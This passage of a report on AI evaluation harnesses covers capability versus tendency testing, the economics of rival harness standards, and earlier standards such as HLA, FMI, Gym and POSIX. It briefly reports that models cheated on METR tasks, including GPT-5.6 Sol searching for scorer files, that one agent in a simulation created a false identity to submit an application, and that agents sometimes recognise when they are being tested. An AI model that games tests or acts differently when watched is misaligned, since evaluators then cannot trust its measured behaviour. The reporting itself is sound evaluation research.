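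METR's usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures. Another team using the same rule could still get a different result, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Cheating made it difficult for METR to measure what the model could do, but someone studying whether the model follows rules would report the cheating as a result.

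Let $B(m,h)$ again be the score of model $m$, this time in a complete set-up $h$. The two kinds of test then aim at different quantities:

$$\text{capability}(m) = \max_{h \in H} B(m,h), \qquad \text{tendency}(m) = \sum_{h} w_h\,B(m,h)$$

Here $H$ contains the set-ups that someone could realistically build, and $w_h$ is the share of use in set-up $h$. A capability test measures the best result, while a tendency test averages results over the ways people actually use the model.

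On the sycophancy questions, Opus gave independent answers 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% with map-reduce. Llama 4's rates were 11.0% and 29.8%. If 70% of use is direct and 30% goes through map-reduce, Opus's expected rate is $0.7 \times 49.0 + 0.3 \times 32.2 \approx 44.0\%$, and Llama 4's is about 16.6%. If all use went through map-reduce, the gap between them would shrink from 27 points to 2.4. To work out a tendency score, a developer has to know or guess how people will use the model.

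Capability tests need a search for the best set-up because one legitimate success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor or a tool was broken. UK AISI's advice to try several settings and choose the best for each model suits this purpose, as does fixing faulty machines and closing loopholes before rerunning a task. However, the highest of many scores will be partly luck, so the tester should check the chosen set-up on new tasks. The result also depends on how hard the tester searched, and a better-funded attacker might find a stronger set-up.

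The same search would spoil a tendency test. A developer who tried 20 prompts and published the safest result would show only how the model behaves with that prompt, which customers may never use. The tester should instead choose the set-up before seeing any scores, using evidence about real use. If a tool often breaks in the real product, the tester should leave that fault in the test and record the tool's failures separately from harmful actions.

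Tendency tests also need many runs to detect rare behaviour, whereas capability tests don't need to measure how often something happens in ordinary use. If an agent leaks private data in one in every 1,000 tasks, it has about an 86% chance ($0.999^{156}$) of completing 156 independent tasks without a leak.

Realism also matters more in a tendency test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In the third joint exercise, agents showed signs of knowing that they were in a simulation in at least seven English tasks. One agent created a false identity and used it to submit an official application, then cautioned the user to use such simulations responsibly. It might not have done the same with a real form.

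Tests of resistance to attack combine the two approaches. The tester keeps the product as customers use it, including its normal safeguards, but searches for the most effective attack. Averaging results over ordinary prompts would miss the danger from such an attack, and removing the safeguards would not show how well the product resists it.

According to Gringras, leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not when they measure the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness scores they publish with new models. Those scores come from direct calls, and the map-reduce results show that they can poorly predict how the same model behaves inside an agent.

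## Why several incompatible standards persist

The MMLU comparison of 2023 showed how much scores could differ between harnesses, yet developers have kept releasing new harnesses and task formats. Economists who study compatibility partly explain this by arguing that users can stay divided between two standards even when all of them would gain from sharing one. Most of their research concerns firms that sell products, while the main AI evaluation harnesses are free, so it applies to AI testing only by analogy.

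### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe direct and indirect versions. The effect is direct for telephones, which are more useful when more people have them, and indirect for computers, because programmers write more software for a popular type. Harnesses probably have both effects, because laboratories can compare results more easily when they use the same harness, and a popular harness attracts more benchmark adapters.

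Switching harnesses takes work because a laboratory has to convert its tasks, train its staff and rerun old models so that it can compare new scores with earlier ones.

Suppose 50 laboratories use harness A and another 50 use harness B, and each gains 1 unit of benefit for every other laboratory on the same harness. Each laboratory then gets 49 units. A laboratory that moves from A to B alone gets 50, a gain of 1. If all 50 move together, each gets 99, a gain of 50. If the effort of switching outweighs 1 unit but not 50, no laboratory will move alone, although all of them would benefit if the 50 moved together.

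If the cost is 20 units, the first laboratory to move loses 19. Moving becomes more attractive as others leave. Once $k$ laboratories have left A, the next one can have $49-k$ fellow users by staying or $50+k$ by moving, so it gains

$$(50+k)-(49-k) = 2k+1.$$

This exceeds 20 once ten laboratories have moved. The first ten move at a loss unless others follow them. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, reach a similar conclusion about gradual changes of standard. Temporary incompatibility disproportionately harms early adopters, which can cause "excess inertia", meaning that too few users switch.

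A fairly small subsidy could solve the problem in the example. It would take 100 units to cover the first ten laboratories' losses, and the other 40 would then switch because they would benefit. The common harness would be worth an extra 5,000 units to the 100 laboratories, and switching would cost 1,000 units in total.

The calculation assumes that laboratories look only at how many users each harness has now. A laboratory that expected others to follow might move first without a subsidy. Katz and Shapiro find that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because buyers who expect one seller to dominate will pay more for its product.

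The two groups also have to agree on which of them switches. If switching costs 20 units, each laboratory that switches gains a net 30, and each one that stays gains 50. Both groups prefer a common harness to the present split, but each would rather the other switched. If the cost were between 50 and 100 units, neither group would gain by switching, even though the 100 laboratories together would. The group that stayed would have to pay part of the other's costs. Katz and Shapiro find that allowing firms to share costs in this way makes them more likely to adopt a common standard.

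In Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model of network competition, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, because it helps smaller rivals catch up. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. A firm's power to block compatibility depends on the method, since any firm can veto a joint standard by refusing to take part, but a single firm can build an adapter without its rivals' consent.

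### Committees, markets and converters

Farrell and Saloner compared two ways of choosing a standard in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). In a committee, the parties negotiate before anyone commits. In a market, each can commit without talking to the others and hope that they follow. The model treats the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in (Farrell and Simcoe, *Four Paths to Compatibility*, 2011).

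The market is faster, but the two sides may commit to different standards at the same time. Suppose two harness makers each have a 50% chance of committing in any month. There is then a 50% chance that exactly one commits and a 25% chance that both do. If each always backs its own design, one contest in three will end with two incompatible standards.

In the 1988 model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better even after allowing for the value of speed. A hybrid does better still. Its members negotiate, but any of them can also go ahead alone, which puts pressure on the rest to settle.

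Converters let both sides keep their existing standards without first agreeing on a common one, and whoever benefits from a converter can pay for it. But a converter can remove the reason to agree. Suppose a converter costs each of the 100 laboratories 5 units and provides 80% of the benefit of sharing a harness with the other group, while switching still costs 20 units.

| Outcome | Units per laboratory in group A | Units per laboratory in group B | Total |
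|---|---|---|---|
| Two harnesses, no converter | 49 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Two harnesses with a converter | 84 | 84 | 8,400 |
| Group A moves to harness B | 79 | 99 | 8,900 |

Without the converter, switching harnesses would raise the benefit to each laboratory in group A from 49 to 79 units. With the converter, switching would lower it from 84 to 79, so group A keeps its own harness, and the total benefit is 500 units lower than with a common harness. The converter is therefore a great improvement if the groups would never have agreed on a common harness, but a loss if they were about to.

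*Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) finds that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that converters can make matters worse. It also finds that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly.

Farrell and Simcoe point out that a converter can favour one platform by working badly, without blocking the other completely. The makers of open-source harnesses would struggle to do this, because anyone can read their code and write another converter. Companies that host models have more opportunity. Anthropic and others, for example, support only some of their own features through the common Chat Completions format. This could be a case of what Farrell and Simcoe describe, but it may also be because new features can be hard to fit into an older format.

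### What keeps AI harnesses apart

Testers want different things from a harness. Lacoste and colleagues say that NeMo Gym grew out of model training, AgentBeats out of competitions, Harbor out of software engineering tests and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard out of academic benchmarking. A training run may call an environment so often that small delays matter, which is why CUBE lets the environment run in the same process as the training software. A safety institute that tests hacking skills cares more about a secure sandbox. Companies that buy AI systems may have other needs, though their influence on harness design is conjecture.

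Some of this variety is useful. Farrell and Simcoe argue that several standards can coexist when users' demand for variety is strong compared with network effects, as with digital image formats. But NeMo Gym and OpenEnv both mainly serve training, so different uses can't explain why their interfaces differ.

Developers also have an interest in choosing set-ups that suit their models. Meta's figure for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge was 18 points above the Open LLM Leaderboard's, and GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with features that OpenAI had designed. Differences this large give companies a reason to resist a fixed procedure, but both set-ups had a legitimate purpose, so neither case proves that a company resisted one for that reason. Some changes of method also don't favour the developer. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified scores over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5,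 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Averaging more attempts makes a score less noisy but doesn't raise it on average.

Researchers may get more credit for releasing a new tool than for maintaining an old one, since a new platform can be the subject of a paper and a bug fix usually can't. This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture. HELM's move to volunteer maintenance in June 2026 and the release of AgentCompass in September are consistent with it. Inspect's ten releases, also in September, are evidence against it, at least for a project backed by a government institute. Farrell and Simcoe describe a related problem in standards organisations, whose members have little reason to pay for improvements that everyone can use for free.

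Secrecy weakens the network effect, because a laboratory that never publishes its settings or logs gains little from using the same harness as others. In the 100-laboratory example, if secrecy cut the gain from each fellow user to 0.1 units, a joint move would bring each laboratory 5 units instead of 50, which would not cover a switching cost of 20. Reuel and colleagues found that public records of developers' own tests often lack basic settings, but nobody has measured whether secretive developers are less willing to share a harness.

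The field also changes faster than standards committees usually work. Lacoste and colleagues forecast in March 2026 that the number of agent benchmarks would double by the end of the year. Farrell and Simcoe cite a survey in which standards practitioners called delay a major problem. They also cite researchers who believe formal standards bodies lost ground to smaller consortia because the formal bodies' procedures were too slow for short product cycles.

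Standardising early avoids some of these delays, because fewer companies have committed to rival designs. But an early standard may not suit later tests. Gym's basic loop worked well until benchmarks such as GAIA2 required agents to do several things at once.

Rapid change can also make it easier to abandon an old standard. Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper describes "excess momentum" as well as excess inertia. Users who switch to a new standard may not consider the loss to those left stranded on the old one. Laboratories that built their tests on HELM could be stranded this way, because its maintainers will add no more evaluations to its leaderboards.

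### How CUBE's designers hope to break the deadlock

CUBE, the proposed standard for packaging agent benchmarks, faces what Lacoste and colleagues call a two-sided adoption challenge. Platforms will hesitate to support it until enough benchmarks use it, and benchmark authors will hesitate to use it until enough platforms support it.

They plan to work on both sides at once. They are recruiting platforms that commit to building connectors, and are converting a set of valuable benchmarks themselves. They also offer templates and practical help to developers of new benchmarks. This in effect subsidises the first laboratories to move. It also resembles the hybrid in the 1988 model, because they invite others to negotiate the design but have already started building it.

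CUBE starts well behind the other platforms. Its own comparison from March lists nine benchmarks for CUBE, more than 30 environments for OpenEnv, more than 40 for NeMo Gym, at least 46 adapters for Harbor and more than 250 benchmarks for AgentBeats. The platforms count different things, so these totals are only a rough guide to size. But if Katz and Shapiro's result applies to free software, the platforms with the largest catalogues have the least to gain from a format that would open those catalogues to everyone.

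Lacoste and colleagues point out that the paper's contributors come from large companies, universities and start-ups that independently ran into the same integration costs. This is good evidence that the problem is widespread but weaker evidence for a single solution, since AgentBeats, developed at about the same time, addresses the same problem with a different design.

They consider several alternatives to a common standard:

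| Alternative | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Let the market choose a platform | Platforms are already dividing by purpose, so no single winner is likely, and the choice of platform will determine which benchmarks a researcher can use |
| Write converters between platforms | Somebody still has to write and maintain a large number of them, and each can introduce faults |
| Agree on a small canonical set of benchmarks | Developers would fit their agents to those tests, which would drift away from real-world performance |

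Economic research gives qualified support to the common view that markets supply too little compatibility. Farrell (2004), in *Should Competition Policy Favor Compatibility?*, concludes that economic logic doesn't prove this view but that it is "more right than wrong", especially where compatibility affects competition between rival platforms. Katz and Shapiro also find that firms as a group have less incentive than society does to make all their products compatible. When only some firms take part, however, they may standardise too readily, because they ignore the losses of those outside.

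Their reply is also weaker if platforms are dividing because researchers have different needs, since separate formats may then suit most researchers well enough. A common format matters most for benchmarks that people want to use for several purposes, such as training an agent on one platform and testing it on another.

The argument against converters is only partly convincing, because a shared format reduces their number just as it does for adapters. With a shared format, the 31 reporting formats in the Every Eval Ever database need 31 converters instead of $31 \times 30 = 930$, and CUBE itself similarly relies on connectors to other platforms. The objection that converters can introduce faults is stronger, because Harbor's GAIA2 adapter made tasks impossible without anyone noticing.

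A small canonical set of tests would make it practical to check every adapter thoroughly. But well-known tests become less useful over time. OpenAI, for example, no longer regards SWE-bench Verified as a meaningful measure of coding ability. Tests in a canonical set would therefore need to be replaced regularly, and somebody would have to decide which ones.

Lacoste and colleagues also accept that critics may prefer a simpler design or a different way of handling simultaneous actions. They answer that having a standard matters more than having the best one, and that waiting for a perfect design would make fragmentation permanent. This argument is persuasive if CUBE can change easily after people adopt it, but every benchmark and connector built on it will make changes harder, so a poor early choice could last a long time.

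### Why agent protocols consolidated sooner

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol soon merged into A2A, which now shares a foundation with MCP. Evaluation harnesses have not consolidated in this way, even on platforms that can use the same protocol. Of the five platforms that Lacoste and colleagues compare in detail, four (CUBE, AgentBeats, OpenEnv and Harbor) can use MCP, but each packages and runs benchmarks differently.

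Researchers have not tested why this happened, so the explanations are conjecture. One possible explanation is that protocols have stronger direct network effects. An MCP server is useless unless a client can connect to it, while a laboratory can learn from running a benchmark on its own harness even if nobody else uses that harness.

Commercial interests probably also contributed. According to Farrell and Simcoe, firms typically prefer to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and keep control of the parts in which they have an advantage. A company that sells an agent benefits when the agent can reach more tools, so it has good reason to support MCP. It has less reason to accept a common scaffold or test procedure, because those affect how its product compares with its rivals'.

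MCP also left the hardest questions open, such as how a scaffold should respond to every error and how a server should word its tool descriptions. Farrell and Simcoe observe that standards committees sometimes avoid deadlock by agreeing on only part of an interface. People who want comparable scores have to settle the questions MCP left open, and each decision can favour some models over others.

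Adopting a protocol is also less disruptive than replacing a harness. A company can add an MCP server to an existing product without changing anything else, but a laboratory that replaces its harness may be unable to compare new results with old ones. IBM's protocol was so new when it joined A2A that few developers can have depended on it.

Leadership may also have mattered. Anthropic and Google each released a working protocol and later handed it to a foundation. Farrell and Simcoe explain that a company can use an outside organisation to assure others that it will keep a technology open, which makes them more willing to build on it. EleutherAI's harness had something of a lead in 2023, when Hugging Face used it for the Open LLM Leaderboard, but it had no comparable influence over companies developing closed models.

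Protocols have also consolidated less than the mergers suggest, since few AI firms reportedly use A2A. Harnesses may be starting to consolidate around Harbor, whose catalogue grew rapidly in spring 2026. More benchmark authors could adopt Harbor if they come to expect it to become the standard, but tests that need shared services would still have to run elsewhere.

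## Earlier contests over standards in simulation and software

Military simulation, engineering software, reinforcement learning and Unix all had rival interfaces long before AI evaluation did. Each field produced a shared interface, but programs that followed it could still give different results.

### Military simulation: messages or function calls

In the mid-1990s, the US Defense Department ran scores of separate simulation programs for training, battle analysis and weapons research. It estimated that it spent billions of dollars a year on them, according to Nextgov's *DOD adopts simulation standards* (1996). The department wanted to combine them at short notice, for example by joining a Navy simulation to one from the Marines.

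Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) already connected real-time simulators of individual vehicles and aircraft, and the Aggregate Level Simulation Protocol connected simulations of larger forces and coordinated their clocks. The US Department of Defense wanted one standard for both jobs and for engineering and analysis. *The Department of Defense High Level Architecture*, by Dahmann, Fujimoto and Weatherly, describes how three contractors proposed designs, a government and academic team merged them, and simulation programs from across the Department tried out the result in four prototypes. The Department approved the High Level Architecture (HLA) on 10 September 1996.

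DIS standardises the messages that simulators send over the network. A tank simulator sends packets in a set format, and any simulator that can read the format can use them. HLA instead standardises the programming interface. The tank simulator calls a function to report its new position, and a separate program, the run-time infrastructure (RTI), passes the information to the other simulators. The standard specifies the function but not the message that the RTI sends.

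This gave RTI developers freedom to make their products faster, but it also meant that two RTIs could follow the standard and still be unable to communicate. In 2014, Ross examined ten RTIs in *Comparison of High Level Architecture Run-time Infrastructure Wire Protocols* and found that no two worked together. Part of the reason is that RTIs save space by sending numbers in place of names such as "speed", and they assign those numbers differently. In Ross's example, the first attribute of the second class of object is number 1 in six of the RTIs, number 4 in three and number 6 in one. An RTI that received a message from one that numbers attributes differently would look up the wrong attribute, even if it could read the rest.

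The RTIs also behaved differently. When a simulator subscribes to a class of object, such as tanks, HLA requires the RTI to announce every tank already in the exercise. One RTI did not announce a tank until the tank's next update. A simulator that joined late would not see a parked tank that sent no updates, even though every simulator had made the correct calls.

Organisers dealt with this by naming the RTI and its version in the agreement for each exercise, which often forced some participants to change theirs. Two working groups considered a common message format. The first thought it was the best long-term solution but feared that standardising it too early would hold back RTI development. The second stopped because too few people volunteered.

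In 2025, more than 28 years after the original HLA was approved, the engineering standards body IEEE approved HLA 4, which offers a partial remedy (SISO, *HLA 4 Approved by IEEE*, 2025). The new version includes a standard set of messages between a simulator and its RTI, according to Pitch Technologies' *HLA 4 in the Cloud*. Möller, Karlsson and Antelius had proposed this in *Towards a Standardized Federate Protocol for HLA 4* (2018) to make RTIs easier to swap. The messages cover only that link, so they don't by themselves let two vendors' RTIs share an exercise.

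### What the mandate achieved

The Defense Department ordered that new simulations comply with the High Level Architecture (HLA) and that programs convert or retire existing ones by the start of the 2001 fiscal year. Route Fifty's *DOD revs simulation models* (1998) reported that from October 1998 the Department would stop funding simulations that could not or would not comply by the deadline two years later. The Department also gave away a runtime infrastructure (RTI) and supporting tools.

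Conversion still took money and effort. One commercial tool that generated HLA-compliant code cost about $35,000, according to *New tools help render simulation systems interoperable* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. An Army engineer at White Sands Missile Range told Route Fifty that he worried about delays in the live data his flight-safety systems needed. He also had to combine HLA with the Army's real-time data standard, which was set by the Range Commanders Council and transferred data differently.

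The order did not produce a single standard. *The Live Virtual Constructive (LVC) Architecture Roadmap* (Henninger, Richbourg and colleagues, 2010) summarises a study of simulation architectures that the Department began in 2007. No architecture was dominant. The Aggregate Level Simulation Protocol had gone out of use, but DIS had survived and newer architectures were also in use, including the Test and Training Enabling Architecture (TENA), which is common on test ranges with real vehicles and instruments. TENA had many of the same capabilities as HLA, but the government controlled it more closely and ran a central help desk for it.

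Henninger and colleagues call the earlier mandates a clear failure and argue that another would probably fail too. Most users thought their existing architecture met their needs, so an incentive to leave it would have little effect. A new architecture would probably just add to the number in use.

Their verdict relies on specialists' experience, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the mandate. HLA did become one of the main architectures, and one of its two predecessors disappeared. The mandate may well have helped HLA spread while failing to remove its rivals.

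### Why gateways remained

A gateway is a program that translates between architectures. A gateway between DIS and HLA has to convert both the data and the sequence of events. For instance, DIS has no separate step for introducing a new aircraft, so the first packet about one has to trigger several HLA calls.

Gateways can add delay and lose information. An exercise that mixes architectures can often use only the features they all share. Organisers also tend to pay for a one-off solution that somebody else has probably already paid for, or to leave out a useful simulation because connecting it would cost too much.

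Henninger and colleagues doubted that a single architecture would remove the need for gateways. Old simulations would stay in service without converting, different runtime infrastructures (RTIs) would still need bridges between them, and every architecture would need a link to the military's real command systems. They also expected specialised users to diverge again and commercial software to eventually offer something better than the chosen standard.

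They recommended improving the gateways first and encouraging the architectures to converge gradually. They chose between options by comparing estimated savings and costs, but the estimates came from surveys of experts because programs did not record their actual costs in a usable form.

Coolahan and Allen's *LVC Architecture Roadmap Implementation* describes a plan to converge the architectures through a shared communications library, which would have let them work together without any change to the simulations. The government soon stopped this work, in the summer of 2010, because of its cost and the number of years before the savings would cover it. Work on gateways continued, and included a common language for describing each gateway's capabilities, another for mapping one data model to another, and performance benchmarks.

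The team also listed more than 40 problems that arise when an exercise mixes architectures, and matched each to the stage of planning where it first matters. The list grew into a recommended practice for exercises that combine DIS, HLA and TENA. IEEE (2013) approved it 17 years after the order to adopt a single architecture.

### Repeating a simulated battle

HLA also offered a way to make runs more repeatable. Suppose a missile destroys a bridge at simulated time 10.0 and a tank reaches the bridge at 10.2. If a simulator handles messages in the order they arrive, a network delay could let the tank cross in one run and stop it in the next.

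An RTI can instead deliver messages in the order of their time stamps, holding each one until no earlier message can still arrive. To make this possible, each simulator that sends such messages declares a "lookahead", the minimum gap between its current time and the time stamp of anything it sends. If the missile simulator is at time 9.0 with a lookahead of 0.5, it could still send a message stamped 9.5, so the RTI holds back the tank's message. Once the missile simulator reaches 9.8, it can send nothing stamped earlier than 10.3, so the RTI can release the tank's message, after the one about the bridge.

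Dahmann and colleagues wanted repeatable runs for analysis, where researchers run the same scenario many times. Simulators with people in them normally keep pace with a real clock and do without repeatability. The High Level Architecture (HLA) made repeatable runs possible but did not require them, because a single rule would have suited one of the two groups badly.

*Comparative Analysis of Standards Management for LVCAR* (Loper and Cutts, 2010) reports that HLA was the only one of the main architectures with a formal compliance certification. The certification covered simulations, RTIs and the descriptions of shared data. TENA had a tool that checked an application against a particular version of its software. Neither check could ensure that two simulations represented their shared world consistently. If one simulator's terrain includes a hill that another's lacks, a tank may be hidden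 in the first and visible in the second, even though both send valid data. Dahmann and colleagues acknowledged from the start that HLA alone could not guarantee that simulations would work together.

### The Functional Mock-up Interface

Carmakers had a similar problem with engineering models. A supplier might model a gearbox in one program while the carmaker modelled the whole vehicle in another, and each program had its own format. Daimler started a European project to fix this, and the project released the first version of the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) in 2010. The Modelica Association, a nonprofit, now maintains the standard, and more than 100 tools support it.

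FMI standardises a package and a programming interface. The package is a zip file that holds the model, usually as compiled code, and a description of its variables. The receiving tool runs the model through a fixed set of C functions. Compiled code lets a supplier share a working gearbox model without revealing its equations.

The package may leave the solving of the equations to the receiving tool or include its own solver. In the second case, called co-simulation, the receiving tool still decides how often connected models exchange values, and this can change the answer. In an invented example, one model holds the water level $x$ in a leaking tank, and a second measures the level and sets the rate of the leak equal to it. The level starts at 1. If the second model's signal stays constant between exchanges, and the exchanges are $H$ seconds apart, then

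$$x_{n+1} = x_n - H x_n = (1-H)\,x_n.$$

The exact level after one second is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368. A tool that exchanges values every 0.1 seconds gets $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$, and one that exchanges them every 0.5 seconds gets $0.5^2 = 0.25$, though both follow FMI correctly.

The FMI project checked implementations against one another in a programme called the FMI Cross-Check. Makers of exporting tools published sample models with input signals, expected results, and settings such as the step size. Makers of importing tools ran the models and submitted their results for comparison.

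This is much closer to a parity experiment than to a test of whether a program accepts the right function calls, because a tool that loaded a model correctly but solved it badly could fail. The check was still narrow. The exporters chose the samples, and each sample ran by itself, so the check could not reveal differences that appear only when models are connected, like the one in the water tank.

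### Gym, Gymnasium and the Atari games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Before 2016, researchers often had to write new code to connect an agent to each environment. In April 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of environments with a common interface. An agent that supported the interface could immediately run in all of them, and Gym soon became the de facto standard, although nobody required researchers to use it.

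*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman et al., 2016) promised to raise an environment's version number whenever the environment changed, because scores from before and after a change would not be comparable. The version number is part of the environment's name, as in CartPole-v1, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

OpenAI gradually stopped developing Gym, and outside volunteers took over its maintenance in 2021. In October 2022 they moved their work to a successor, Gymnasium, under a new nonprofit, the Farama Foundation. Around the same time they replaced the single `done` value returned by `step` with separate `terminated` and `truncated` values.

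The distinction between finishing a task and running out of time affects learning. Many agents estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for the state that follows, and they count that later value as zero if the task is over. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up, with a discount of 0.99. If it could balance the pole for ever, the value of each state would be

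$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

CartPole-v1 stops after 500 steps even if the pole is still upright. A learning algorithm that treats this as a true ending gives the last step a value of 1, instead of the $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$ it would give after accounting for the time limit. Later versions of the old Gym reported time limits in a separate field, but a programmer could easily overlook it.

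The change made the interface clearer but broke much existing code, which expected four returned values and now got five. The maintainers supplied wrappers that convert old environments to the new form, but a wrapper can pass on the distinction only if the old environment recorded it.

A shared interface did little to standardise how researchers ran their tests. The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play old Atari games, and many researchers used it through Gym. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) reviewed how published studies had used it. Some studies ended an attempt when the agent lost a life, others only when the game was over. Studies also trained agents for different lengths of time and summarised their results differently. Some reported the agent's best performance during training, which tends to be higher than its performance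 at the end.

They also objected that the games were deterministic. The same moves from the same start always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves without reacting to the screen. Researchers had tried to prevent this in different ways, such as starting each game after a random pause, and these differences were another reason scores weren't comparable.

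Machado and colleagues proposed a single procedure in which attempts end only when the game ends, the agent can use all 18 joystick actions in every game, and researchers report scores at fixed points in training. To stop memorisation, they proposed "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance on each frame of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. If a memorised sequence depends on 20 changes of action at exact moments, the chance that all of them happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

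Gym then encoded some of these choices in its version numbers, but not obviously. Breakout-v0 has sticky actions, while Breakout-v4 does not. The later ALE/Breakout-v5 restores them but, contrary to the 2018 recommendation, offers only the joystick actions that matter in Breakout by default. All three use the same calls. A paper that reports a score for "Breakout in Gym" therefore omits a setting that can decide whether memorisation works.

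### Unix and POSIX

By the early 1980s, Unix had split into two main families, one from AT&T and one from the University of California, Berkeley, and computer makers were adding their own changes. Programs written for one version often needed changes to run on another.

For example, a program can ask Unix to run a particular function when the user presses Ctrl-C. AT&T's System V and Berkeley's version used the same name for this call, but the request lapsed after its first use in System V and stayed in force in Berkeley's version. A second Ctrl-C could therefore stop the program on System V.

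A users' group published a proposed standard in 1984, and IEEE approved the first version of POSIX in 1988. POSIX specifies a programming interface so that programmers can compile the same source code on different systems. For signals such as the one sent by Ctrl-C, it defined a different call, `sigaction`, which keeps a program's request to handle the signal in force. Old programs could keep using the old call, and new programs could use `sigaction` as a portable alternative.

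The US government made POSIX part of its purchasing rules, and its standards institute, NIST, ran a certification scheme with a test suite. This gave sellers a strong reason to comply, but the POSIX component Microsoft built into Windows NT supported only the basic calls, not the standard's separate shell and utilities. It helped Windows qualify for contracts without making it a practical replacement for Unix.

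Certification later passed to an industry body, now called The Open Group, which also owns the Unix trademark. Apple has had versions of macOS certified. Most Linux distributions have never been certified, but they follow POSIX closely enough to run much of the same software. The widespread use of Linux has probably done as much for portability as certification has.

POSIX made it easier for a second team to run the same program, but it does not guarantee the same output. For example, it doesn't specify the order in which a system lists the files in a folder. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D*, found that a widely used set of Python scripts for chemistry assumed that files would arrive in a particular order. The scripts ran without an error on both macOS and Ubuntu Linux but calculated different values from the same data.

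### The four cases compared

| Standard | Mandate | Reference implementation | Conformance test | Converters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | Defense Department order and funding rule | Free RTI from the Department | Formal certification | Gateways to DIS and TENA |
| FMI | None | Sample models and checking tools | Comparison of numerical results between tools | Import and export functions in each tool |
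| Gym and Gymnasium | None | The library itself | Automatic check of an environment's calls and data | Wrappers for old environments |
| POSIX | US government purchasing rules | No official one | Government test suite, later industry certification | Compatibility layers on other systems |

A mandate was neither necessary nor sufficient for a standard to spread. FMI and Gym spread without one because they saved their users work immediately. The Defense Department paid for many of the simulations it wanted to change, and it still couldn't get everyone to adopt HLA. But all four standards succeeded at least in part, so they are not evidence of how often voluntary standards disappear.

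Reference software made standards easier to adopt, but it also created problems. Gym's library was in effect the standard, which kept its users on the same interface but also meant that a change to one call affected nearly all of them. The Defense Department had considered a single runtime infrastructure (RTI) for everyone. Once several suppliers wrote their own, their RTIs had difficulty working together because the standard did not define the messages exchanged between them.

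The conformance tests differed most in whether they checked results. Gymnasium's checker can confirm that an environment returns five values of the right types, but not that the game plays correctly. The FMI Cross-Check compared numerical results. AI testers could do something similar by publishing saved model replies with agreed marks and checking that every harness assigns those marks. This would have exposed the different answer-extraction code in the three institutes' GSM8K tests without new model calls, but not their different limits on reply length, which change the replies themselves.

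Converters remained in use after every attempt to agree on a standard. This is some reason to improve and test benchmark adapters even if one format eventually becomes standard, since old benchmarks, like old simulations, may never be converted to it.

### Where the analogy with AI testing fails

HLA, FMI and POSIX exist mainly to make programs work together. If a supplier's gearbox model runs in the carmaker's tool, both companies benefit. AI testers also want to rank competing products, and a prompt or scaffold that helps one model may lower another's rank. Agreement is harder when such details decide the ranking, a problem that makers of flight simulators seldom faced when choosing a message format.

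The FMI Cross-Check could compare results with an expected answer. Two good solvers should produce nearly the same curve for the same gearbox model, so a large difference means something is wrong. But two correct runs of an AI agent can take different steps and end differently, so a tester needs repeated runs to tell whether a difference comes from a faulty adapter or from chance.

A POSIX test suite can stay public for years because an operating system that passes every test has usually become more useful. But a developer can raise an AI model's score on a public benchmark by training on it, without improving the model's wider ability. Unlike a simulation model of a gearbox, an AI agent can also search for the scorer's files during a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks.

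The Atari work is the closest parallel, since it too involved rival agents, competitive scores and undeclared differences in procedure. But the games were decades old and no company was going to update them, so a team could run exactly the same Breakout years later, an advantage AI testers often lack.

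## What standards bodies and regulators require

Governments and standards bodies have mostly told evaluators what to plan, record and report. None of the laws and guidance described below requires a particular harness or agent protocol. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires reproducible evaluations but does not limit how far a second team's score may differ from the first team's.

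### How a formal standard is made

ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, share a committee on AI called SC 42. A new standard usually starts when a national standards body proposes it and the committee's members vote to take it on. Experts in a working group write a draft and revise it until the committee broadly agrees. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A shorter final vote may follow before publication.

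ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Harbor went from version 0.1 to 0.27 in just over a year, and at that rate it would go through about 74 more minor versions during one ISO project. MCP, which has two releases a year, would go through six versions.

A shortcut lets recognised outside organisations submit a finished specification directly for the national vote. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2021. MCP could in principle take the same route, since the Linux Foundation hosts it too. But SPDX's developers released version 3.0 in April 2024, when the ISO/IEC text was still version 2.2.1, and an ISO/IEC version of MCP could fall behind in the same way.

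In March 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a pilot project to save time at the start of the process by writing "zero drafts", complete proposals that a standards body can take up and change. One of the first two topics is AI testing. NIST took comments on an outline until September 2025, and its project page lists the testing draft as still at that stage. A good zero draft could save a committee months of writing, but it would still have to go through the votes.

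### Testing standards from ISO/IEC and Europe

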